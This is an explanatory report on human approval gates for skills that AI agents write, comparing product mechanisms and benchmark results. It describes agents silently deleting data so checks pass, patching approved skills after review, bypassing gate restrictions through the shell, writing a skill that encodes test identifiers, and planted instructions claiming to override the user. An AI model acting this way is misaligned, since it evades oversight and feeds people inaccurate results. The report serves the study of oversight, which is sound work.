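# Human review of skills that AI agents write for themselves: approval capacity, skill quality and audits

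## What an agent-written skill is, and what a review gate does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, and querying services, and uses the results to choose its next step. Without storage, whatever it works out along the way is lost when the session ends. One way to keep it is in a skill, a stored procedure that the agent loads when a task calls for it. A skill is usually a text file named SKILL.md with optional scripts. People write many skills by hand or install them from public marketplaces. An agent-written skill is one that the agent drafted from its own work. An agent's skill library is the set of skills it can load.

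A review gate is a rule that keeps a new or changed skill out of use until a person approves it. The draft stays a proposal, which the agent cannot load, until a person reads it and either adds it to the library or rejects it.

### The parts of a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open document that defines the format, requires only that a skill be a folder containing a SKILL.md file that opens with a short header. The header holds a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The rest of the file is free text. The specification recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases, but doesn't require a particular format. Optional subfolders hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

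Individual products add their own conventions. Nous Research's *Skills System*, a documentation page for the Hermes agent, gives a template with four headings: when to use the skill, the procedure, known pitfalls with their fixes, and how to verify that the procedure worked. Real files are often less complete. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) classified by hand the sections of 238 public skills from popular repositories. Of these skills, 49.2% had step-by-step instructions, 31.1% had pointers to reference files, 23.1% stated in the body when to use the skill, and 18.5% had guidance on handling errors.

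*SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill more abstractly, as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which returns yes or no based on the agent's observations and goal. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to a call to another skill. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. R is the interface, with a name, parameters and a return value. In a SKILL.md file, the description corresponds to C, the steps and scripts to π, and the verification section, if there is one, to T. The match is loose because the file is only text, and a language model has to make the judgement at each point. Still, the parts can fail separately. For example, the description can trigger correct steps on the wrong tasks, or the verification section can contain a check that a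 wrong procedure always passes.

### Loading in stages

At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Anthropic, which introduced the Agent Skills format, puts these in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the skill's full body, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens scripts and reference files only when a step needs them. A library of 200 skills therefore takes up about 20,000 tokens at startup, whereas loading every full body could take up to a million.

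The description thus both documents the skill and triggers it. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, stresses that the match between task and description is probabilistic, and no compiler confirms that the right skill fired. A user can remove this uncertainty by calling a skill by name. Because this one line in the header decides which tasks the steps are applied to, it deserves as much care from a reviewer as the steps do. The reviewer may also be the last person to read a bundled script, since an agent normally runs it without reading it and only its output reaches the model (Destefanis, 2026).

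### When agents write skills

According to Nous Research, Hermes records a skill after completing a multi-step task that is likely to come up again, after finding a way around errors, and after a user corrects its approach. A background review after a session can also propose skills. Skills should contain "lessons, not logs", according to the documentation. A pitfall should be written as a general rule with a clause giving the reason, and without dates, ticket numbers or quoted chat.

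This is hard because the agent may have seen only one episode on each of these occasions, and it has to write a rule for all future episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 public skill files and suspect that many began as saved conversations, because leftover file paths, installation notes and model names often appear together in them. They call this a hypothesis and did not test it.

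Agents were building their own skill libraries before the file format existed. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played the video game Minecraft and stored each skill as program code. The language model GPT-4 wrote a program, the game ran it, and the resulting messages and errors went back to GPT-4 for another attempt. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, judged from the state of the game whether the program had achieved the task. If the critic approved the program, the agent added it to the library. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. For later tasks, it retrieved the five most relevant programs from the library. No person took part in deciding what to store. Without the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. The critic also made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.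 A wrong rejection like this leads to a retry, while a wrong acceptance leaves a bad program in the library, which does little harm in Minecraft.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A company asks its agent for a weekly sales report, built from an export of the web shop's orders. On the first Monday the export fails in the reporting script, which stops at rows without a currency. The agent removes those rows, the script runs, and the user gets a report. The agent then saves what it learned:

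```
name: weekly-sales-report
description: Builds the weekly sales report from the shop's
  export. Use when someone asks for weekly sales figures.

When to use
  Every Monday, or when a manager asks for last week's sales.
Procedure
  1. Download last week's export.
  2. Delete the rows that have no currency.
  3. Run scripts/report.py on the remaining rows.
Pitfalls
  The script stops with an error at any row without a currency.
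Verification
  The script finishes without an error and writes report.pdf.
```

The rows without a currency are real sales. The shop system leaves the field empty for orders that staff take by telephone, say twelve rows out of 400, worth 3% of the week's revenue. Every report now runs without an error but is 3% too low. The error message was the only sign of a problem, and the skill removes the rows that caused it before the script can raise it. Destefanis notes that a skill that fails to trigger, or that the agent does not follow, lowers the agent's performance on the task, "often without a visible error". In the sales case the agent does follow the skill, which makes the fault even harder to notice.

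### Approval, scan, test run and permission

Such a draft can go through several kinds of check before it is used, and product descriptions do not always distinguish them. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems that create or revise skills, and sorts the checks made before a skill enters the library into formal proof, unit tests, a language model's verdict, human review, and no check. It lists Voyager under unit tests, although Voyager's final check was a verdict by GPT-4. When a system is said to "verify" its skills, it therefore helps to find out whether a person, a test or a language model does so.

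In approving a skill, a person decides whether the agent should work this way from now on. A reviewer who reads step 2 of the sales skill can ask what those rows are, though they may not ask, or even read that far.

A scanner is a program that searches skills for dangerous patterns, such as passwords, commands that delete files, or instructions planted to hijack the agent. Hermes has separate settings for its scanner and its approval gate, which Nous Research describes as independent. The sales skill would pass a scan because it contains nothing a scanner looks for. Scanners also flag legitimate skills, because a keyword search cannot distinguish a skill that handles passwords from one that leaks them. Zhang and colleagues looked at 108 appeals against scan verdicts on the skill marketplace ClawHub and found that 63 concerned credential-related patterns in legitimate security-auditing skills.

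In a test run, an agent performs the task with the skill loaded, and a person or program judges the result. Destefanis explains that this differs from testing ordinary code because a skill does nothing until a model reads it, so the test covers the model and the skill together, and the outcome varies between attempts. It therefore makes sense to measure a pass rate over several runs. Most outputs have no single correct form, so the judge needs a rubric. A script bundled with the skill is ordinary code and can be tested as such. The sales skill passes every time if the rubric only requires a complete report. For it to fail, somebody has to think of adding a check that compares the total with the accounts.

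Permission applies to a single action, just before the agent takes it. The coding agent Claude Code supports hooks, which are handlers that run automatically at fixed points in a session and that the model cannot skip. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it. Badhe and colleagues give a related rule for skills, under which a skill may activate only if every tool it declares is permitted in the current situation. Such rules limit what a faulty skill can access. But the sales skill only downloads a file, edits a copy and runs a script, and a person asked about each action separately would reasonably approve all three.

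A skill's header may include an allowed-tools field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking again. Agent Skills marks the field as experimental, and only some products support it. In those that do, a reviewer who approves the skill also permits the agent to use the listed tools for actions that nobody has seen yet.

### One decision for every later use

Someone who approves a command sees its exact text and the situation in which it will run, and it runs once. A skill can run many times, and its reviewer sees only the text, because the agent will later choose when to use it, on different data each time and possibly with no one watching. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish tools, which an operator can govern with a permission for each one, from skills, which need levels of trust, a sandbox, and a record of where they came from.

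If a wrong skill does harm c at each use and the agent uses it n times before anyone notices, the total harm is n × c. For the sales report, one mistaken approval leads to 52 wrong reports in a year, and n is likely to be large because no error appears. Skills can also call other skills, so a quarterly forecast skill that starts from the weekly reports inherits the missing orders. The benefit of a good skill multiplies in the same way, so a gate that rejects or delays too much also does harm. A useful procedure that waits in a queue for three weeks is unavailable for every task in those weeks.

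It would matter less if people repaired skills later, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that they do. Hong and colleagues followed 142 skills through their revision histories from October 2025 to June 2026 and found no sign that departures from published authoring advice became rarer. The skills came from public repositories and people may have written most of them, so this is indirect evidence about agents' own libraries.

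Even after approval, the text of a skill is still advice that the model may follow, postpone or skip, as Destefanis notes. If a reviewer adds "compare the total with the accounts" to the sales skill, the model is more likely to make the comparison, but someone has to put that step in a hook to guarantee it.

### What a reviewer looks for

A fault is anything in a skill that a careful reviewer would reject. The sales-report skill, or a slightly different draft of it, could contain any of these:

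| Kind of fault | How it could read in the sales-report skill |
|---|---|
| Wrong step | "Delete the rows that have no currency." |
| Trigger too broad | "Use for any task that involves a spreadsheet." |
| Trigger too vague | "Helps with reports." |
| Check that proves nothing | "The script finishes without an error." |
| Missing caveat | No line mentions that deleting rows lowers the total. |
| Suppressed errors | "If the script reports a problem, ignore it and continue." |
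| Destructive action without a question | "Afterwards, empty the export folder." |
| Exposed secret | "Log in to the shop with the password Spring2026." |
| Content that goes out of date | "Convert euros at 1.08 dollars." |
| Dependence on one computer | "Read /Users/dana/Downloads/export.csv." |
| Incident in place of a rule | "On 4 May row 212 failed and Dana said to skip it." |
| Claim to authority | "These instructions override what the user asks for." |

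Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on public skills, covering the description, the body, the organisation of supporting files, content that does not belong in a skill, safety, portability, and scope. They found that 91.8% of the files failed at least one check. That figure includes trivial faults, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name (44.3%), and they warn against reading it as the share of skills that are broken. A more serious fault, found in 52.3% of the files, is a description that gives no guidance on when to use the skill. Dangerous faults are much rarer. Passwords, personal file paths and switched-off safety checks together affect 5.8% of the files, and unconfirmed destructive actions or suppressed errors affect 4.7%. Among files explicitly marked as AI-generated, 18.9% had a safety defect, compared with 8.2% of the rest. This difference does not establish whether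 AI authorship is the cause, since many AI-written files carry no mark and careless authors may be more likely to leave one in.

Hong and colleagues checked the 238 skills for 26 "skill smells", their term for breaches of authoring advice. They used simple scripts to detect five of the smells and a language model to detect the other 21. The model flagged 69% of the skills for having no validation step and 71% for omitting common caveats. These numbers are rough because the detector agreed only moderately well with human labels (its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 out of 1). The advice also came from 29 online sources rather than from experiments showing that breaching it causes harm.

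Neither catalogue has a category for the first row of the table. Both cover how a skill is written and packaged, but a clear, tidy, portable skill can still contain a wrong procedure. Zhang and colleagues caution that a well-formed file can be generic, stale or unsafe. In the sales example, an automatic check might well flag the weak verification line. But to reject step 2, a reviewer has to know that an empty currency field means a telephone order, and that fact is not in the file.

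## How agents' skills are held back until someone approves them

A reviewer who knows about the telephone orders can stop the sales-report skill only if they see the draft before the agent uses it. Several agent products offer some form of approval, but by default most of them let agents use at least some new or changed skills without a person approving them. The evidence comes mostly from the makers' documentation, which describes how approval should work but doesn't report how it has performed.

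### Hermes: a folder of pending writes

By default, Hermes and the background review that runs after a turn can add and change skills without approval. Nous Research suggests turning on the approval setting for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, or for users who want to watch what the agent is learning.

With the setting on, the agent calls the same tool as before, but Hermes stores the result in a folder of pending writes instead of changing the library. This applies to everything the tool can do: create, rewrite, patch or delete a skill, and add or remove a supporting file. Pending writes survive a restart. The user can list them with a one-line summary of each, open a diff (a comparison that marks added and removed lines), and approve or reject each one. Until the user approves a change, the agent keeps working with the old version.

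This is a full review gate, but users can easily approve writes without reading them. Hermes shortens long diffs on messaging platforms, so someone who approves from a phone may accept lines they have not seen. The full diff is available on the command line. The approve command also accepts "all" in place of a proposal's number, so a user can add 30 waiting writes to the library with one command without opening any of them.

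Hermes also has a linter, a program that checks the form of a skill. It warns, for example, when the main file exceeds about 24,000 characters or contains many issue numbers. These warnings go to the agent and never block a write, so they do not replace the reviewer.

### OpenClaw: proposals that the agent may apply

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and often talk to through chat apps. Its system for agent-written skills is called Skill Workshop. In their June 2026 announcement, *Skill Workshop*, the developers explained that they included a review step because a bad skill has a lasting effect.

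The reference page of the same name, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, set out the mechanism on 31 May 2026:

1. The agent writes its draft to a file called PROPOSAL.md. The draft has no effect yet, because only a SKILL.md file counts as a live skill.
2. If the draft changes an existing skill, OpenClaw stores a hash of that skill, a short fingerprint computed from its content. Any edit to the skill produces a different hash.
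3. The user or the agent can revise the draft, reject it, or put it in quarantine for a closer look.
4. When someone applies the draft, OpenClaw checks whether the live skill still has the stored hash. If not, it marks the proposal as stale and writes nothing.
5. OpenClaw runs its scanner on the proposal again.
6. It saves the information needed to restore the old state, and then writes the new SKILL.md.

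The second scan blocks the write only if it produces critical findings, according to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, from September. Lesser warnings remain visible.

None of the six steps requires a person, because the agent can call the apply action itself. In May, OpenClaw by default asked the user before letting the agent do so. By July, according to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* page for that month, the agent could apply, reject or quarantine a proposal without a further prompt unless the user set the approval policy to "pending". OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list this change as the removal of "redundant" prompts. The prompt is redundant when the user has just typed "apply the proposal", but the new default also removes it when the agent decides on its own to apply one.

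Under the July defaults, the proposal stage made changes orderly and reversible but did not require a person to approve them. It had one firm restriction: the background reviewer, a separate model run that looked for lessons in finished work, could draft proposals but could not apply them under any policy.

If users set the policy to "pending", proposals waited for their approval. The approval prompt showed the proposal's number, the target skill, the description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text. For the sales-report skill, a reviewer would learn that the agent proposes to save a procedure for building the weekly sales report, with one supporting file and about 400 bytes of instructions. These details are accurate, but they give no sign of the instruction to delete rows, which is in the text that the reviewer has to open separately. The prompt could leave out a great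 deal, since a proposal could contain up to 40,000 bytes of instructions by default and as many as 64 supporting files.

### OpenClaw after July: from approval to undo

In July, OpenClaw's autonomous learning was off by default, and when a user switched it on, it could only produce proposals. The August release replaced the on/off switch with three settings, "off", "propose" and "auto", and new installations started in "auto". Existing users kept their earlier choice when they upgraded.

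The September documentation describes two ways a skill could change in "auto" mode. OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring* explains that if the agent noticed during a task that a skill it had just used was wrong, it drafted a repair, which OpenClaw scanned and applied immediately. New sessions then loaded the repaired skill. The second way was the background review, which edited skill files directly with ordinary file tools, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*. There was no proposal, no scan afterwards and no snapshot to restore, and OpenClaw advised using backups to recover from unwanted edits.

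Anyone who wanted to review every change now had to combine two settings, "propose" mode and the "pending" policy. ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, recommended both in October. In "propose" mode alone, the agent could still apply its own proposals. The "pending" policy covered only proposals, so without "propose" mode the background review could still edit skills directly.

On 15 October, OpenClaw published a beta version that dropped proposals. Every change took effect at once, and the user could undo it afterwards. ClawDocs warned that the upgrade tool changed the "propose" setting to "off" and exported waiting drafts without installing them. Background learning would therefore stop for users who had asked to review what the agent learned.

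By 28 November a narrower "propose" mode was back. In that day's version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the mode holds back only the changes that come from the background review. This review looks at a conversation after ten model iterations and makes at most one change, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*. In "propose" mode it saves the change as a complete draft, which the user can compare with the live skill in a diff, then apply or discard. But if a user asks the agent for a skill during a conversation, the agent writes it directly to the library, even in this mode. OpenClaw also doesn't announce new drafts, so users have to check for them.

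In OpenClaw's default "auto" mode, new skills aren't held for approval, so the agent can use one before anyone has seen it. This makes a good procedure available immediately, and a user who dislikes a change can undo it with one word because OpenClaw saves the previous version first. A scanner still rejects text with critical findings, such as a password.

All of this helps with faults that people notice. But the sales-report skill produces a complete report every Monday, so nobody has a reason to press "undo". The user may not even know the skill exists. OpenClaw shows a notice in its control interface, but messages in chat channels are off by default, and Slack never gets one. By the time someone discovers the fault, the last correct version may be gone, because OpenClaw keeps only the ten newest versions of each skill.

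### Merge: employees submit, administrators publish

Merge provides a skill library shared across an organisation's agents. According to Merge's *Reviewing submissions*, an employee uploads a skill and submits it for review. An administrator sees the full SKILL.md, a list of the other files and the submitter's name, and then approves or rejects the skill. Agents cannot see the skill until it is approved.

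When an employee submits a new version of a published skill, agents keep using the old version during the review. A two-week review of a small improvement only delays the improvement, but if the new version corrects a serious error, agents keep making that error for those two weeks.

The employee who submits a skill chooses who will receive it, such as two departments or the whole organisation. The administrator cannot change this choice when approving the skill, and it stays the same in later versions, so Merge advises administrators to check the visibility setting before they decide. The setting matters because an instruction to delete orders without a currency, for example, might be right for a department whose export contains only test orders and wrong for every other.

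Merge's process meets every part of the definition for shared skills that ordinary employees write. Administrators, however, can publish their own skills without anyone else reviewing them. Merge designed the process for human authors. An employee could submit a file that an agent drafted, but the administrator sees who submitted the skill, which may not be who or what wrote it.

### Edits and private skills that bypass review

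Some agents that save their own procedures, such as DotCraft, require approval to create a skill but not to change it later. DotCraft's *Agent Skill Self-Learning* lists approval as required for creating or deleting a skill, but not for rewriting or patching its main file or for adding or removing supporting files. The agent can therefore replace the whole text of an approved skill without asking again.

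This matters even if the agent has no bad intent. Suppose the first draft of the sales-report skill tells the agent to stop and ask about rows without a currency, and the user approves it. Some weeks later, the agent patches the step to delete those rows and avoid the interruption. Such patches are part of normal use, since DotCraft encourages repairs to skills that turn out to be stale or incomplete. The user's approval covered only the earlier version. Self-learning is on by default, so new users get this arrangement without choosing it.

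Private skills are a different kind of exception. In Merge, an employee can publish a skill without review by setting its visibility to "Only me", on the grounds that there is nobody else to protect. This is reasonable if the skill affects only that person's work. But other people may depend on the skill's results even if they can't load it. If a private skill produces a report for the whole management team and leaves out the telephone orders, every reader gets the incomplete report.

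OpenClaw made a similar exception for personal skills on shared installations. According to its *Personal library authoring*, the system publishes such a skill after validation and a scan, without creating a pending draft. Publishing requires a current message from an authenticated person, which scheduled jobs and autonomous reviews cannot supply. This ensures that someone asked for the skill, though they may never have read its text.

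A gate can also miss changes because it covers only one way of writing a file. Hermes holds back changes that the agent makes through its skill tool. In July, OpenClaw instructed agents to use its workshop tool and not the shell or general file tools, which works only if the model follows the instruction. OpenClaw cautioned in September that restricting the background review's file tools to the skill folder did not restrict the review's shell commands. For shared folders that must stay unchanged, Nous Research recommends file permissions, which the operating system enforces.

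### What can change while a proposal waits

Reviewers are often away when an agent requests approval. In July, OpenClaw's approval prompt expired before the agent's tool call timed out. The proposal then stayed pending, the library didn't change, and the user could decide later. OpenClaw told agents not to keep repeating an expired request, since repeated requests would put pressure on the reviewer to approve. Under the November default, a change stays in place until somebody reverses it, even if no reviewer has responded.

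The skill can also change while a proposal awaits approval. For example, an agent might propose on Monday to add a chart to the sales report, and on Tuesday the user might manually correct the step about missing currencies. The proposal is a complete file that still contains the old step, so applying it would overwrite the correction. OpenClaw's hash check prevents this, because the user's edit changes the hash and makes the proposal stale. The agent then has to revise its draft against the current version. The drawback is that even correcting a typo in the skill makes the proposal stale.

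A proposal can also change during review, and the hash of the old skill does not detect this. A user might read a draft and approve it after the agent has revised it. OpenClaw's August release fixed this by tying each decision to the exact revision the reviewer had seen, so a later revision needs a new review. A reliable approval step needs both checks to make sure that the reviewer approves the text that will go live and that this text replaces the version it was written for.

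The number of proposals that can wait for review is also limited. OpenClaw's proposal system allowed 50 per workspace by default, later 50 per agent, including those in quarantine. Users could set the limit anywhere from 1 to 200. The November version holds up to 50 drafts per agent, and background reviews save nothing new when the list is full. The limit therefore affects what the agent can learn as well as what the reviewer has to read.

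### Approval each time the agent uses a skill

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who build agents, instead requires approval when an agent uses a skill. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Agent Skills* (2026), an agent needs approval by default to load a skill, read one of its supporting files or run one of its scripts. The agent pauses and sends a request to the application it runs in. If the user declines, the agent is told and can explain the limitation or suggest another way.

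This gives permission for a single action and doesn't approve the skill itself. A faulty skill can stay in the library indefinitely, and the agent must ask again each time it uses the skill. If the sales-report agent loads its skill and runs one script each Monday, its user answers two requests a week, or 104 a year. Each request shows the tool's name and arguments, so the user sees that the agent wants to run report.py but not that an earlier step deletes rows.

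Asking for approval at the time of use is useful because a script that is harmless on a test system may be dangerous on a live one. The two kinds of approval therefore complement each other.

Microsoft calls the approval step "host approval", where the host is a program. In Microsoft's example code, the program prints each request and then approves it automatically. This is normal for a demonstration, but a developer who copies the code will have an approval step that involves no person. Microsoft also lets developers approve read-only actions by rule and reserve human review for scripts.

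### Correcting a draft instead of rejecting it

Many drafts are mostly right, and a reviewer who can only accept or reject them must either let a fault through or lose a useful procedure. OpenClaw's original interface dealt with this through a "Tweak it" button that opened a conversation with the agent about the draft. In Merge, the administrator rejects the submission and can add a reason, which Merge urges them to do because it is the only feedback the author gets.

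In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) built a more detailed review interface for emails, plans, code and the agent's memory. It doesn't cover skill libraries, but the problem is similar. The agent submits its work to a local server and waits while the user reviews it in a browser. For a plan, the user can edit, reorder or delete single steps before anything runs. For code, the user can approve some parts of a change and request a rewrite of others, or expand a file to see more context, since diffs often show too little of the surrounding text to judge a change. With such an interface, a reviewer of the sales-report skill could keep the download step and remove the deletion.

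The evidence for AgentClick is three demonstrations. In one, a user added two requirements to a plan for training an image classifier, and the agent carried them out. In another, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in one email, and the agent used the same style in its next reply without being told. Zhuang and colleagues present this as a success, and it probably is for tone, but the agent also turned a single correction into a standing rule, which is how the sales-report fault arose. They did not run a controlled user study, so it is unknown whether people catch more errors with this interface than in a terminal.

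AgentClick also connects to the agent through skills, which are text files with instructions on when and how the agent should submit its work for review. This makes AgentClick easy to add to existing agents. But the model can skip these instructions like any others in a skill, and then the work never reaches the reviewer.

### Records of approvals and versions

Merge records who approved each version of a skill and when. It logs submissions, approvals and rejections as separate events under the name of the person who acted, and it keeps rejected versions in the skill's history. An organisation can therefore find out who approved a faulty skill and whether someone had already rejected an earlier version with the same fault.

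OpenClaw's November version keeps a feed of the 500 most recent changes for each agent, showing who made each change and when. Whoever makes the change, often the agent itself, can add a short line explaining why. The earlier proposal system also had fields for the goal of a skill and the evidence behind it. For the sales report, a note such as "the script stopped at rows without a currency" would have given a reviewer a reason to ask what those rows were.

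In September, OpenClaw's comparison of a skill's current and earlier versions showed changes to the instructions but not to the header or supporting files. Someone who relied on it would miss a description that had changed from "weekly sales figures" to "any spreadsheet", or a rewritten script.

### The gates compared

The table shows each system with its approval function switched on. The "default" column shows what a user gets without changing any settings.

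| System | What the gate covers | Who decides | What the reviewer sees | Default | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Every change through the skill tool | The user, singly or for all at once | One-line gist; diff on request, shortened in chat | Off | The change stays pending |
| OpenClaw, July 2026, "pending" policy | Applying, rejecting or quarantining a proposal at the agent's initiative | The user | Description, file count and size; text opened separately | Off; on in May | The prompt expires and the proposal stays pending |
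| OpenClaw, November 2026, "propose" mode | Changes from the background review only | The user | Reason and diff, or full text for a new skill | Off; changes apply at once | The draft waits; at 50 drafts, reviews save nothing new |
| Merge | Employees' shared skills and new versions of them | An administrator | Full SKILL.md, file list, submitter, visibility | On; private skills exempt | The submission waits and the old version stays live |
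| DotCraft | Creating and deleting a skill, but not editing it | The user | An approval request like those for files and shell commands | On | No new skill and no deletion |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Each loading, reading or script run | The application, which may ask a person | Tool name and arguments | On | The agent stays paused |

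## How good self-written skills are, and what human curation adds

How much a review gate can help depends on the quality of the drafts that reach it. In 2026, several research groups measured the quality of skills by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. In most comparisons, skills that agents wrote without testing changed the results by only a few points in either direction. Curated skills, which people wrote or selected, helped far more. Skills that agents repeatedly tested and revised themselves did better on average than the curated ones. None of these groups tested what happens when a person approves or rejects an agent's drafts, so their results are only indirect evidence about review gates.

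### Skill quality as a measured difference

The quality of a skill, q, is the agent's success rate on a set of tasks with the skill minus its success rate on the same tasks without it:

q = p(with the skill) − p(without the skill)

If an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts without a skill and in 55% with it, q is +15 percentage points. A negative q means the agent does better without the skill. Because q depends on both the agent and the text, a well-written skill can still have a q of zero if the agent never loads it or if it contains only information the model already had.

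The result also depends on what counts as success. Suppose that without the sales-report skill, the agent finishes a report in six of ten attempts, three of them with the right total. With the skill, it finishes all ten, but every total is wrong. The skill's quality is +40 points if the test only checks for a finished report, and −30 if it compares the total with the accounts.

### Curated and self-written skills on 87 tasks

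Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, built a benchmark of 87 tasks in eight domains, including software engineering, finance and natural science. They estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with its data, a reference solution and a script that passes or fails the agent's result, so no language model acts as judge. The agent makes three attempts at each task under each of these conditions:

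- **No skill.** The agent gets only the task instruction.
- **Curated skills.** The agent can also find and load skills that contributors took from public repositories or based on their own professional experience. The skills may contain expertise for a class of problems but not the answer to the task, and the instruction never names them.
- **Self-written skills.** One session of the agent writes skills for the task without solving it, using skill-creator, Anthropic's own skill for writing skills. A fresh session then attempts the task with only those skills.

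Li and colleagues ran the first two conditions on 18 configurations, each of which combines a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and loads its skills. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Self-written skills, which they tested on three configurations, lowered the pass rate on all three:

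| Configuration | No skill | Self-written | Curated | q, self-written | q, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for curated skills are somewhat optimistic. They chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale, which averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills. They also dropped candidate tasks on which results did not measurably differ between conditions.

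Even these skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points, usually because the skill prescribed one heavy procedure without saying when a simpler one would do. Tasks with short or medium-length skill texts gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest texts gained 0.7. Five tasks is a small sample, but reviewers have little reason to trust a draft more because it looks thorough.

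### Why self-written skills scored below no skill

To find out why the self-written skills did so badly, Li and colleagues read a small number of runs in which the conditions differed sharply. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skills and solved the task in the same run, and it sometimes used up the run writing skills. On a task that asked for the parts of a 3D scene as files, the agent had already produced a correct export in a temporary folder, but the run ended while it was still writing the skill.

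Other skills were wrong. One task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill included a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its script converted them. Two attempts ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill contained the opposite warning. The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the maintainers changed the test ten days later to accept the millimetre reading too.

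The clearest success of a self-written skill was also of doubtful value. In the first session, the agent saw the web application that it would have to repair in the second, and the skill it wrote listed the faulty components and the identifiers that the test would check. With this skill, the agent got a perfect score on a task where the curated skill scored zero. Such a skill would look excellent in a company's library after its first use, but it would be useless for any other application.

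These cases don't fully explain the results. A skill that the agent never opens can't help, but it shouldn't lower performance by 11 points either. Li and colleagues say their figure combines the effects of the skills' content, the agent's failure to find the skills, and interference between writing and solving, so it is weaker evidence about the text of the drafts than it first appears.

### The same comparison in finance

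*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) repeated the three-way comparison on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio under constraints, estimating losses in a crisis and extracting figures from company filings. The same authors' earlier paper, *FinSkillBench* (2026), reports on the same 17,820 attempts, so the two papers count as one study. Programs scored each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The main analysis covers eight models, with 5,280 attempts per condition. It excludes a ninth model that ran out of turns on every attempt.

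| Condition | Mean score | Change | Median tokens | Median time | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 | | 19,952 | 60 s | 7.5 |
| Curated | 0.528 | +0.162 | 22,546 | 50 s | 7.3 |
| Self-written | 0.371 | +0.005 | 40,034 | 77 s | 9.3 |

The gain from self-written skills is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.002 to +0.011), and the agent used twice as many tokens with them. The extra tokens would matter less in a real library, where a skill written once can be used many times. In this study, the agent wrote new skills in every attempt and used them once.

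Bek and colleagues also measured the effects of the curated packages' two components separately. Each package contained written instructions and tested programs, such as one that computes an optimal portfolio. The instructions alone raised the mean score by 0.056. The programs alone raised it by 0.195, more than the whole package did. An agent with both had to spend some of its 12 turns reading.

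Most of the curated advantage therefore came from working calculators, which the self-written skills did not have. Comparing only the text is fairer, and human instructions scored 0.422 against 0.371 for self-written ones, a lead about a third the size of the headline 0.162. In a smaller follow-up with four models, where the agent could read its documents in full, self-written skills scored 0.039 higher than no skill, and human instructions scored 0.066 higher than self-written skills.

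Some of that lead came from knowing how the scoring worked. Bek and colleagues wrote the curated packages for this benchmark. One task asked the agent to name a portfolio's main risks, and the scoring program accepted only four exact labels, which the human-written instructions listed. When the team later corrected the scoring, the gain from the curated package on this task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 across the six models that ran without serious technical failures.

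Good results on single tasks did not carry over when Bek and colleagues tested one model on a chain of nine tasks for one client mandate. The agent had access to curated skills for every stage. At the first stage it misread the client's investment limits, and at later stages it checked the portfolio against that misreading and reported no problems. None of the 33 portfolios met the client's actual limits.

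### Why the estimates differ

Self-written skills lower scores by around 10 points in the current version of SkillsBench, compared with an average of 1.3 points in an earlier version cited by Jiang and colleagues. The gain from curated skills has hardly changed from the earlier average of 16.2 points. The larger loss is not a sign that agents have become worse at writing skills, because the benchmark changed how they write them. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier condition as a single model call that produced a skill from the task instruction. The current version has the separate writing session, the skill-creator and the handover to a fresh agent. The tasks also changed, from 86 in 11 domains, by Bek and colleagues' account, to 87 in eight.

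*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also measured skills that agents wrote without a long revision process. The table gives all results in points out of 100.

| Study | How the agent wrote the skill | Change against no skill |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, earlier version | One model call | −1.3 |
| SkillsBench, current version | Separate session with skill-creator | −8.1 to −11.5 |
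| Bek and colleagues, main run | During the task, within 12 turns | +0.5 |
| Bek and colleagues, follow-up | The same, with documents readable in full | +3.9 |
| SkillEvolver | Skill-creator, with AI agents in the human roles | +4.0 |
| Tao and colleagues | Before solving the task | −2.6 |
| Tao and colleagues | Skill-creator without human interaction | +2.5 |
| Zhong and colleagues | One pass, from one example of the task | +20.2 |

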